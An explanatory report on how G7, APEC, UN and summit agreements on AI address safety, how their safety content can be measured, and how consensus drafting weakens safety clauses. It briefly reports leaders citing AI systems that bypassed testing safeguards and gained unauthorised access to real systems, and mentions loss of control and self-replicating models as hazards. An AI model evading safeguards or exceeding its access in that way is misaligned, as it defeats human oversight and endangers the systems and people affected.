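# AI safety risks in multilateral and bloc-level AI cooperation agreements

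## What AI cooperation agreements are and what counts as a safety risk

An AI cooperation agreement is a joint text in which governments, sometimes with companies or international organisations, state what they plan to do about artificial intelligence. Governments have written many since November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. They have written them at later summits, in the United Nations, and within blocs, which are standing groups of states that issue joint texts. Most of these agreements mainly cover training, access to the technology and its use in industry. Far less of the text covers how an AI system could cause serious harm, and some agreements omit the subject.

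Two examples show how differently these agreements can treat safety. In June 2025 the leaders of the G7 (2025), a group of seven rich democracies, issued a five-page statement on AI for prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". In November 2026 a number of governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), they agreed to test the most advanced models for loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Canada held the G7 presidency for the first text and signed the second. The same government can therefore leave safety out of one agreement and accept a good deal of it in another, so at least part of the explanation must lie in how such texts are drawn up.

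### Kinds of text and what they oblige a state to do

A treaty is an agreement that is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Treaties on AI are rare. The best known is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024.

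A declaration states intentions and creates no legal duty. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reported that in February 2025 Canada signed a convention on AI and, separately, a declaration, the closing statement of the Paris AI Action Summit. The convention binds Canada once Canada ratifies it, while the summit statement does not require ratification. The United States and the United Kingdom had both signed the convention in September 2024 but declined to sign the statement. Their refusal suggests that governments expect to be held to even a non-binding text, either at home or at the next summit.

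A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. The Paris text of November 2026 is a "call" in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a "declaration" in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and both in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). All three versions open with the same sentence. None of these names makes the text binding, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as a non-binding communiqué. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) also counts ten companies among the signatories, and companies cannot be parties to a treaty.

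A resolution is a decision that an international body takes under its own rules. The UN General Assembly can make recommendations to states but cannot give them orders, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. The Security Council can give states orders, though its binding decisions concern threats to peace. A General Assembly resolution on AI is therefore not binding, even on states that voted for it. However, it does settle wording that diplomats reuse for years, and it can create new bodies, such as the scientific panel on AI that the Assembly set up in August 2025.

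In an action plan, governments list steps and often say who should take them and by when. The duty is still political, but outsiders can check whether it was met, which they cannot do with a declaration that only promises to "promote" trustworthy AI and sets no deadline. For example, G7 leaders told their ministers in 2025 to deliver a workplan on AI and energy before the end of the year, so anyone could check in January whether they had done so.

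The founding agreement of an organisation is usually a treaty, and it goes further than any of the other types of text above. States that join typically accept a budget contribution, a voting rule and some duty to report or cooperate, and the organisation continues to operate after the summit ends. Many texts call for an organisation without founding one. In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The 22 leaders who endorsed the call asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. The call does not bind anyone or set up an agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out, and states would still have to negotiate that.

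### The standing bodies and their decision rules

Six bodies account for many of the texts on AI. Most of them work by consensus, meaning they adopt a text only if no participant objects.

| Body | Who sits in it | How it adopts a text |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States; the European Union also takes part | Consensus, with no charter or permanent secretariat; the country that holds the year's presidency leads the drafting |
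| APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation) | 21 economies around the Pacific, among them the United States, China, Russia and Japan, with Hong Kong and Taiwan as separate members | Consensus; commitments are voluntary |
| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and since 2024 and 2025 also Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates | Consensus, with no founding treaty |
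| ASEAN (Association of Southeast Asian Nations) | 11 states, since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025 | Consultation and consensus, under the ASEAN Charter |
| African Union | 55 African states | Consensus; if that fails, the assembly of leaders can decide by a two-thirds vote |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members, with one vote each | Simple majority, or two thirds on important questions; in practice it adopts many texts without a vote |

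The United States and China sit together in only two of the six, APEC and the General Assembly.

The AI summits have no fixed membership, and a host can open a finished text for signature, so a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign while the others go ahead. Stanciuc reported that the United States sent its Treasury secretary to the Paris talks of November 2026 but did not sign. A host who accepts missing signatures can keep wording that a consensus body would have to drop.

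### Three categories of risk

In this report, a safety risk is the chance that an AI system causes serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. The definition draws on the International AI Safety Report 2026, which sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, surveyed the evidence for it.

Misuse, or malicious use, is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps cause. The standard example is someone getting step-by-step help from a model to make a biological weapon. A malfunction is harm that nobody intended, such as when a model gives a nurse the wrong drug dosage or writes faulty code for a control system. Systemic risk comes from the spread of AI through a society and can arise without misuse or malfunction. If employers everywhere automate the same entry-level work, young people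 may suffer even though each model does what its owner wants.

Loss of control is a type of malfunction in this scheme, because the system pursues something that its developers and users did not want. Unlike a wrong dose, it can no longer be remedied by switching the system off or correcting it. According to Hindustan Times, the leaders who endorsed the September 2026 call referred to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those were malfunctions, but an episode of that kind becomes loss of control only when the people in charge cannot stop it. Loss of control can also overlap with misuse, since a person could deliberately release a system that nobody can then recall.

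Diplomats have tended to list loss of control separately from other malfunctions since the first summit, at Bletchley. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, lists the hazards that governments recognised there, including lower barriers to cyberattacks and bioweapons and the difficulty of keeping control of increasingly autonomous systems. The Paris signatories of 2026 worked from a similar list, which according to ABC Color included cybersecurity, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

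Systemic risks make agreements hard to classify. The G7 leaders' 2025 statement discusses pressure on energy grids, workers in transition and developing countries at risk of exclusion. If these count as safety risks, the statement is a safety text even though it doesn't use the word "safety". The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 raises the same problem. eTrade for all, a platform on digital trade and development, judged that it ended the predominant focus on long-term risks and reinforced the focus on short-term ones such as jobs and consumer protection. The platform also classed market concentration as a "middle-term risk". The Paris statement covers many more risks under this classification than under the narrower definition of safety.

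The narrower definition of safety risk is more useful here because it distinguishes between agreements that the wider one groups together. It excludes job losses, market concentration and the AI divide (the gap between countries in access to AI and in influence over its development), however serious they are. It does cover a simultaneous failure at many banks that rely on the same faulty model, because a malfunction causes the damage.

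### What "safety" and "security" mean in practice

Negotiators do not keep to any one definition. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments mentioned bias, privacy and deceptive content as well as the dangers of frontier models. Fifteen months later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that bias and freedom of speech would not be its concern, an announcement that makes sense only if people had taken "safety" to include them. (An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks.)

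"Safety" also commonly refers to child protection. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency published the Paris Declaration, which includes passages on frontier models. The Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter for AI that is "safer" for children, followed a day later. G7 digital ministers, meeting in Paris under the French presidency, instead used "secure" for AI and kept "safety" for minors online. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities* lists both "secure AI" and online "safety" for minors among their priorities. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* uses two meanings on one page. It lists the country's work with the network of AI safety institutes and a statement on gender-based online harassment, for which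 the country's eSafety office led the delegation.

"Security" is also ambiguous, and can mean protection from what AI systems do. In October 2026 the United Kingdom and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security. The text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reproduces, presents the new arrangement as a continuation of a 2024 "Science of AI Safety Partnership". The earlier *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), announced closer work between the two governments' AI safety institutes. The renewed version provides for exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, possible staff exchanges and coordinated testing. It also adds standards work and the sharing of sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The partnership still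 covers model testing under its new label, so counting only the word "safety" would wrongly suggest that the two governments had retreated from this work.

Security can also mean protecting supply chains (chips, minerals, data centres and know-how) from disruption or theft. The Prime Minister of Canada's (2025) summary of the 2025 G7 summit lists "securing critical minerals supply chains" directly above the item on adopting and sharing AI. A government can secure its supply chains without changing how AI models behave, so supply-chain security does not count as safety, even where a text places the two side by side.

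Translation further obscures the difference between safety and security. The English title of the Paris text has "safety and security", while the French has only *sécurité* and the Spanish press wrote *seguridad*. Each word covers both English terms, as the Chinese *anquan* does. Negotiators who work in several languages may therefore agree on a word without agreeing on which danger they mean, and only the clauses below the title can make that clear.

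### Capacity building and industrial cooperation

Capacity building, one of the two subjects that fill most agreements, means helping a country gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions it needs to use and govern AI. In a typical clause, participants in the Paris summit of February 2025 stressed the need to "assist developing countries in artificial intelligence capacity-building" (Prime Minister's Office, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). The usual justification is the AI divide, and the help usually goes from countries that have the technology to countries that do not.

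Industrial cooperation is joint work on adoption by firms, supply chains, investment, computing power and start-ups, from which each partner expects a commercial return. In a typical example, the G7 leaders undertook in 2025 to publish a common blueprint for the adoption of AI by small and medium-sized firms and to support those firms' "access to compute and digital infrastructure". Industrial cooperation often overlaps with help for developing countries. In the same statement, the leaders offered these countries help with "gaps in AI infrastructure and capacity", and chip makers can sell to the data centres built with that help.

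Capacity building and shared standards can both overlap with safety. A government that trains another country's regulators to test models for dangerous capabilities builds capacity and also reduces a safety risk. The September 2026 call rests on this idea. Hindustan Times reports that the call's signatories want countries in every region to have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation capabilities, partly to keep the gap between countries from widening. The text published by the St Kitts Nevis Observer describes Britain and Canada developing interoperable AI security standards, which could spread good protective practice and also spare firms from meeting two sets of rules.

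Such a clause belongs under both headings if the drafters have named the testing or the hazard, but often they have not. For example, the Paris statement of February 2025, as released by the Prime Minister's Office, promises support for capacity-building projects in eight fields, including data, computing power, talent, financing and "audit". The list gives only that one word, so an audit could mean testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack, checking hiring software for bias, or checking the origin of training data.

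## How the safety content of an agreement is measured, with the G7 as the test case

The four main ways to measure what an agreement contains are counting words, calculating the share of the text given to a subject, sorting the clauses into categories by hand, and having a language model sort them. These methods can give sharply different results for the same document, as the G7's texts on AI show. The G7 is a useful test case because its membership has not changed since Russia's participation ended in 2014. Changes in the texts between 2018 and 2026 therefore cannot come from a change of signatories, although elections changed several of the governments and a different country leads the drafting each year.

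### Counting words

One way to measure an agreement's safety content is to count words, which anyone can repeat with a text search. The journalist Jakub Kraus (2025) began his analysis in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* with the absence of the word "safety" from the G7 leaders' 2025 statement. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) of the research institute RAND Europe found that the leaders frequently used the words "growth", "prosperity" and "competitiveness".

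The same search gives odd results in other G7 texts. The G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) uses "safety" three times. In the declaration that the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted in Paris in May 2026, all four hits concern minors online. The search misses the declaration's passage about AI that helps someone develop chemical or biological weapons, which is under the heading "Promoting Secure AI". The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which the leaders adopted at the Evian summit in June 2026, contains the word once, in the phrase "social safety nets".

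Stock adjectives cause a different error by inflating keyword counts. Diplomats have used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI since 2023, and it appears in the title of a UN General Assembly resolution, as Digital Watch's *G7 Italy summit unveils AI action plan* notes. Each use adds a hit to a search for "safe", but the phrase commits nobody to anything. The word "safe" appears once in the G7 leaders' 2025 statement, in the title of an earlier plan on AI in the workplace. The leaders cited that plan while promising a voluntary collection of best practices for preparing workers.

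Counts are even less reliable across languages. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, so a search of a Chinese text finds passages about dangerous models along with passages about data protection or national defence. The results of searching an English translation depend on which word the translator chose. For example, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Chinese action plan released in Shanghai in July 2026 covers "security governance". The Chinese term is probably *anquan zhili*, which could be translated equally correctly as "safety governance", but a search for "safety" would find only the second translation.

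### Measuring the share of text

Longer documents tend to use any given word more often, so some researchers calculate the share of a text that concerns a subject. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has done this for decades of summits. *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, by the group's legal director, Nancy Scott, reports 3,927 words on digital subjects in the leaders' 2023 texts, or 13 per cent of the total, and 2,157 words in their 2025 texts, or 43 per cent.

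The share of the G7 leaders' texts devoted to digital technology more than tripled from 2023 to 2025, although the leaders wrote 45 per cent less about it. The share rose because the texts became much shorter, shrinking from about 30,000 words to about 5,000, as Scott's figures imply.

Shares of commitments have the same weakness. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reports that 47 per cent of the leaders' commitments in 2025 were on digital matters. But the leaders made only 150 commitments that year, which Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026) describe as a drop of 68 per cent. Digital commitments also rose from 33 in 2024 to 70 in 2025, so the share reflects both a real increase and a smaller total.

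For safety, the larger problem is that a share measures how much attention a topic gets, not what the drafters wrote about it. Scott's category includes AI, quantum technology and ordinary information technology, regardless of what the drafters wanted to do with them. According to her figures, AI accounted for about 28 of the leaders' commitments in 2024 and about 47 in 2025, the year "safety" disappeared from their statement on AI. A very short passage can also be important. In the May 2026 declaration, the ministers described how AI systems could fail or help malicious actors in two sentences, about 2 per cent of the text.

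### Coding clauses by hand

In hand coding, people divide a text into clauses or sentences and assign each to a predefined category. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) is a typical example. The researchers went through American and Chinese documents line by line, using categories adapted from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University. They could tag a passage for both the risk it described and the way of governing it. They relied on expertise and joint review rather than calculating how often coders agreed.

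The AGORA database's original categories apply to whole documents. Its entry for the G7's 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* summarises the code as voluntary guidance that promotes "safe, secure AI". Such a label helps someone find the code but does not show which clauses name a hazard or who has to act on them.

The G7 Research Group also codes by hand, and counts a sentence as a commitment if it is collective, politically binding and about future action. This rule is fairly clear but leaves room for judgement. Scott's article gives 23 AI commitments for the Charlevoix summit, while an earlier page by the G7 Research Group gives 24.

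Cutting a quotation short can distort the measurement more than a miscount. Bitter writes that the leaders at Evian agreed to share data and to adopt impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Anyone who codes that sentence as he quotes it will record a major commitment to test AI models. But he is quoting the G7 leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors, and the full sentence gives the purpose as evaluating the "impact on minors' safety". The leaders also wrote only that policymaking "benefits from" such evaluations, and then promised to support them.

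Because coders make such mistakes, a careful study has at least two people code the same material and reports how often they agree. A raw percentage can flatter them when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 5 of 100 clauses as being about safety, and 3 of those clauses are the same. They agree on 96 clauses, because both marked 3 and neither marked 93. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 per cent by chance, so kappa is only 0.58. If each coder had marked half of the clauses and they had still agreed on 96, kappa would be 0.92.

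Kappa, which measures agreement between coders after correcting for chance, can be low even when coders usually agree, if most items fall into one category. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, shows this effect in real data. Two coders classified incidents, most of which fell into a single category, and kappa was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for their three decisions. The study recommends reading kappa together with the raw percentage of agreement. The same advice applies to AI agreements, because most of their clauses have nothing to do with safety.

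### Coding with language models

A language model can apply the same instructions to far more documents than a team of people could read. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to code 49 AI policy documents. The researchers converted the documents to plain text, checked the conversion, and gave the model one complete document at a time. A smaller model compared the codes from two rounds, and people reviewed the results. The researchers made all the model calls on 7 July 2026, at a setting that keeps random variation low. They recorded separately whether each document was legally binding, which is sensible because a treaty and a declaration can describe the same hazard in the same words.

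Giving the model the whole document reduces the risk of the error in Bitter's quotation, where the second half of a sentence changes the meaning of the first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which also used a model's help, further guarded against errors by working from the full original text, never from summaries, and by recording a risk only if a specific passage supported it.

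The rule about summaries matters for the G7 because a UK government web page introducing the May 2026 text changes one of its terms. The page, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), lists "AI safety" as the first subject of the commitments, where the ministers wrote "Secure AI". A coder who relied on the page would wrongly record the ministers as using a term they had avoided.

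There is some evidence that language models code text well. *The Law of Stop* cites a 2024 article by Jonathan Choi, who found that GPT-4 performed about as well as human coders in legal research, and a 2025 article by Petter Törnberg, in which the same model beat expert coders on political messages from social media. Newer models are more capable. But social media messages are usually blunter than communiqués, whose drafters may have chosen a vague phrase so that two governments could read it differently. A model's accuracy on social media messages therefore does not establish its accuracy on communiqués.

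Few researchers have published content analyses of the AI texts that governments negotiate with one another, although there is enough material to study. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) cites a count of more than 50 international initiatives on AI governance by October 2023. The G7 Research Group's work comes closest to such an analysis, but Scott's figures do not separate safety from other aims, and Kraus read the G7's texts closely without setting out a coding scheme. None of the studies above reports how well two coders agreed on the safety content of a joint text.

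### A scale from 0 to 3

Because there is no established measure, this report uses its own scale, called the safety level. The scale is based on the narrow definition of safety risk.

| Safety level | What the text contains | Example of a clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of safety | Governments will give small firms access to computing power |
| 1 | Safety only as a general aim | Governments will promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
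| 2 | Specific hazards | AI models could help someone build a biological weapon |
| 3 | A commitment, body or procedure that addresses specific hazards | National institutes will test models for that ability and compare results |

A text takes the level of its highest-level clause. A string of approving adjectives counts as level 1 at most, even if it includes "safe" or "secure". If governments give a task to a body that works on a particular hazard, the clause counts as naming that hazard. A mention of an existing safety process counts towards level 3 only if governments promise to work on the hazard itself, so a promise to publicise the process is not enough. A clause that makes the task optional, for instance with "as appropriate", stays at level 2. If doubt remains, the lower level applies.

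The scale measures content, not legal force, so a voluntary code can reach level 3. It also does not measure breadth, so a text that deals with one hazard in detail can score as high as one that deals with ten. The hazard therefore has to appear next to the score.

### The G7 texts from 2018 to 2026

| Text | Decisive phrase | Safety level | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders, Charlevoix vision, June 2018 | "promote safety and transparency" | 1 | None specific |
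| G7, Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | "introduce monitoring tools and mechanisms" | 3 | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replicating models and others |
| G7 leaders, Apulia communiqué, June 2024 | "deepening coordination between respective institutes", in a published summary | 3 | Those that AI safety institutes study |
| G7 leaders, AI for prosperity, June 2025 | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" | 1 | None specific |
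| G7 digital ministers, May 2026 | "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks" | 3 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| G7 leaders, growth statement, June 2026 | "as appropriate, enhance information sharing" | 2 | Cyberattacks |
| G7 leaders, call on minors, June 2026 | "assess the progress of this work" | 3 | Harm to minors only |

The G7 leaders mentioned safety three times at Charlevoix, always in a list or next to another general aim. For instance, they encouraged industry to address "potential misuse" but did not say what kinds of misuse they meant. Most of the other commitments concern skills, adoption and trust.

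The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is far more specific. It asks companies to test models before release for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for offensive cyber capabilities, and for the ability to copy themselves or train other models. It also asks companies to share information about incidents and publish test results. The code is voluntary, but the G7 governments promised to develop proposals for monitoring whether companies follow it, which brings the text to level 3.

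At Apulia, Italy, in 2024, the G7 leaders promised to "harness the benefits and manage the risks" of AI. That promise alone is level 1. They also agreed on closer coordination between national institutes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 Apulia Declaration including measures regarding artificial intelligence*. Digital Watch identifies these as the American and British AI safety institutes and their counterparts elsewhere. The coordination commitment reaches level 3 under the rule on tasks for specialised bodies.

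The 2025 statement is the hardest to place. Under the rule on publicity, it stays at level 1, the same as Charlevoix, even though only one of the two texts uses the word "safety", three times. A generous coder could award the 2025 statement level 3 because the leaders referred to the Hiroshima process five times and promised to "raise awareness" of the framework under which companies report on the code. But that promise appears under the heading "Unlock AI opportunity through trust-building", and its stated purpose is to make small firms and their customers more confident about using AI.

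In May 2026 the G7 ministers promised to start discussions on making different methods of AI risk assessment comparable, and to include members of the renamed international network of AI safety institutes. A promise to hold talks is modest, but the ministers had named the hazards and did not qualify the promise with "as appropriate". The leaders at Evian used that phrase when they asked the G7's cyber expert group to share information about frontier models. They also asked finance ministers to discuss the "potential risks" of AI, without specifying any.

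The G7 leaders' call on minors deals with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which fits the definition because it is misuse of an AI system that causes serious harm. The leaders told ministers to meet regularly and to assess progress by the end of 2026. The same document would score 0 on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Canada, France and Italy, which chaired the later meetings, had different aims, and the documents differ in kind. A code for AI developers will name more hazards than a statement on prosperity, whatever the governments think about safety. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported the growth statement as guests, and Brazil and India supported the call on minors as well. But the G7 members still had to accept every word, and their membership was fixed, so a change in membership cannot explain the changes in the documents.

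### Kraus's explanation of the change

Kraus describes a "full circle" from early enthusiasm, through growing concern about safety after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, back to a focus on prosperity. The safety levels for 2018 to 2025 fit his account. He finds the same shift outside the G7. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, for example, AI companies pledged to limit the risks of AI to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it.

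Kraus gives four main causes: the change in US policy under President Trump, competition with China, pressure from industry, and AI's growing commercial success. In his view, American influence matters most but cannot explain everything. In late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models. Kraus connects this with the rise of Mistral, a French AI company co-founded by a former French secretary of state for digital affairs.

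The French example is good evidence that the shift had begun before Trump returned. It does not show how much each cause contributed, because all four were growing at the same time. The G7 texts do not show this either, because the United States changed presidents and the G7 presidency passed from Italy to Canada between the 2024 and 2025 summits.

The G7 texts published after Kraus's article are evidence against an explanation based only on the Trump administration. In December 2025 the G7's industry and digital ministers met in Montréal to advance "economic competitiveness and prosperity" (G7, 2025). The UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025), which summarises their text, lists "AI for growth" but has no heading on safety. Less than six months later, with the same US administration taking part, the ministers named chemical, biological and radiological misuse. By then the US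 was moving towards a policy that Tanner and colleagues call "security-focused", and the leaders at Evian cited the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models as the reason for their requests. More capable models may therefore have brought hazards back into the G7's texts, although the change of presidency from Canada to France could have had the same effect.

### Whether a missing word means a missing policy

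The Hiroshima AI Process continued while the word "safety" was absent. Its official list of results, *Documents of Achievement*, has entries for the Japanese, Italian and Canadian presidencies, so work went on in 2025. An action plan followed in March 2026. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), the ministers then commended a revised reporting framework and welcomed more developing countries into the group of states that support the process. Kraus himself lists other work that continued, including joint testing by several AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, though he considers such efforts "increasingly the exception".

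The wording of the texts supports the same conclusion. In 2023 and 2024 the G7's standard phrase was "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. By 2025 it had become "secure, responsible and trustworthy", without "safe". The ministers kept the new phrase in May 2026, even though they restored much of the earlier substance in the same section by returning to weapons and cyberattacks.

Not all of the safety content returned, however. The 2023 code covers nuclear risks and models that copy themselves, but the ministers mentioned neither in 2026. They wrote about misuse, design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but not about systems that people can no longer control. Counting the word "safety" could not have detected that omission, because drafters can describe self-replicating models without using the word.

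Kraus was right that the leaders had stopped describing hazards in 2025. This matters because leaders use their texts to tell ministers and officials what to work on, but the texts are weaker evidence of what officials were already doing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts from Evian do not mention the Hiroshima process. Someone who read only the leaders' statements would conclude that the process was active in 2025 and abandoned in 2026, even though the G7 revised its reporting framework that year.

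## How consensus drafting weakens or removes safety clauses

Under a consensus rule, a single objection can remove a clause from a joint text. Governments seldom have to object in public because they usually raise their objections weeks earlier by editing a draft. A safety clause can lose most of its content this way even if no government opposes AI safety as such.

### From first draft to adoption

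The sequence is much the same in most bodies. An invented clause illustrates it: "Governments will test frontier models for loss-of-control risks before release and share the results." The clause names a hazard and a procedure, so it starts at safety level 3.

Officials of the host country write the first draft, often called the zero draft. They copy heavily from earlier texts, because a delegation cannot easily reject a sentence that its own leaders accepted a year ago. They also leave out what they expect other governments to refuse, so some safety clauses are dropped before any other government sees them.

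Each delegation then sends the draft home for comment. A trade ministry may see "before release" as a delay for exporters, a defence ministry may want an exemption for military models, and an industry ministry may not want foreign competitors to see test results. Officials who support the clause have to win these arguments before their delegation can defend it in the negotiations.

The host collects the comments and puts square brackets around any words that at least one party has not yet agreed to. The invented clause might then read, "Governments [will] [are encouraged to] test [frontier] models for [loss-of-control] risks [before release] and share [the results] [experience, as appropriate]."

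Negotiators settle most of the disputed, bracketed wording in long meetings and trade the last few phrases. They may drop a phrase on AI in return for one on tariffs. Deletion is often easiest because ministries at home then have no new wording to approve. Some bodies finish with a silence procedure, in which the chair circulates a text that is adopted unless someone objects by a deadline.

If the talks fail, the host can publish a chair's statement, which does not require the other members' consent or commit them to anything. Papua New Guinea published one in 2018, when APEC's leaders could not agree on a declaration. A chair's statement can keep a strong safety clause, but only as the host's own view.

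By the end, the invented clause might read "We encourage the exchange of experience on responsible AI, as appropriate," having dropped from level 3 to level 1.

### Phrases that weaken a clause

The Shenzhen Outlook, which the leaders of APEC's 21 economies adopted on 19 November 2026, uses many of the usual phrases. It describes the forum's principles as "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building" and later encourages the "voluntary exchange of good practices" on innovation (APEC, 2026, English text). The second "voluntary" adds nothing legally, but it makes it harder to criticise a government that does not take part.

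The phrase "as appropriate" lets each government decide whether a clause applies to it, which is why the G7 leaders' request at Evian stayed at level 2. "Encourage" has a similar effect. The APEC leaders "encourage economies to address potential risks", but they lead those economies themselves, and the wording doesn't commit any of them to act.

"Take note of" is weaker still. In 2001 the UN General Assembly decided that "takes note of" and "notes" express neither approval nor disapproval. The Shenzhen Outlook uses verbs that form a rough scale from strongest to weakest. The leaders "endorse" a plan for transport and other connections, "welcome" a framework on digital trade, and "commend" APEC's efforts to advance discussions on technology, including its AI Initiative. In the Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), the leaders note that ministers for digital affairs and AI met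 during the year.

The phrase "respecting national sovereignty" matters more for safety than for most subjects. A state that wants to check another's models needs access to them, and the phrase gives the other state a reason to refuse. Governments can run training courses without any foreign inspection. The Outlook has a milder equivalent on energy, under which each economy chooses its energy mix according to its own priorities.

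### An illustration in numbers

Suppose each party independently accepts a given clause with probability 0.95. The clause survives only if all *n* parties accept it, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. The table is only illustrative, and both acceptance rates are assumptions.

| Number of parties | Survival if each accepts with probability 0.95 | Survival if each accepts with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
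| 7, as in the G7 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 21, as in APEC | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 193, as in the UN General Assembly | 0.00005 | 0.14 |

The right-hand column shows why drafters like vague wording. If a general phrase raises each party's probability of accepting a clause from 0.95 to 0.99, the probability that all 21 parties accept it more than doubles.

The last row shows that the model is flawed. Under the model, a clause that needs the consent of 193 states has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being adopted, yet the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024.

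One error is to assume that governments object independently. Those with similar industries and alliances tend to object to the same things. If APEC's members fell into three groups that always agreed internally, a clause would survive with probability 0.95³, or 0.86, instead of 0.34.

The model also treats all states alike. A small economy that blocks a summit text on its own can expect other states to penalize it in other negotiations, so it will often give way, while the United States or China can hold out. Suppose 20 members each accept a clause with probability 0.99 and one powerful member is as likely to refuse as to accept. The clause then survives with probability 0.41, and most of the risk of losing it comes from the powerful member.

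A refusal does not always remove the clause. Some hosts settle a text before other countries sign it, so when the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris in February 2025, the text did not change. Negotiators can also make the disputed part optional, as they did for the private sector in the Council of Europe's AI convention. In a consensus body, they usually try weaker wording first, so a clause is more likely to be diluted than removed.

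### APEC's talks on AI in 2026

In July 2026, APEC's members could still agree on a text explicitly about AI. In a statement issued at a forum in Chengdu, China, they encouraged AI development that "prioritizes security" and "addresses risks" (APEC, 2026, English version), and supported open-source models with strong safeguards. The statement mentions no specific hazard, so it is at level 1. Where the English version has "security", the Chinese version has *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

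APEC's digital and AI ministers were more specific, though mainly about online issues. CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI* lists data breaches, online fraud, privacy, supply-chain security and child safety among the areas where they agreed to cooperate.

China, as host, wanted more from the leaders. EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026) reported on 14 November that China was seeking a "Shenzhen declaration" with practical results on AI, among other subjects. Two days later, APEC described a statement China had proposed on the digital economy, AI and human well-being. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026), which relayed APEC's description, the proposal called for wider use of AI and for action against the risks of unsafe AI development. EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts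 Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) adds that the proposal covered health care, education and energy and called for "safe and trusted development". Neither report quotes the draft, so "unsafe" could refer to dangerous models, poor data security or both.

On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' talks, said that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI. According to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, he listed safe deployment among the subjects they had discussed. He did not say exactly what they had agreed.

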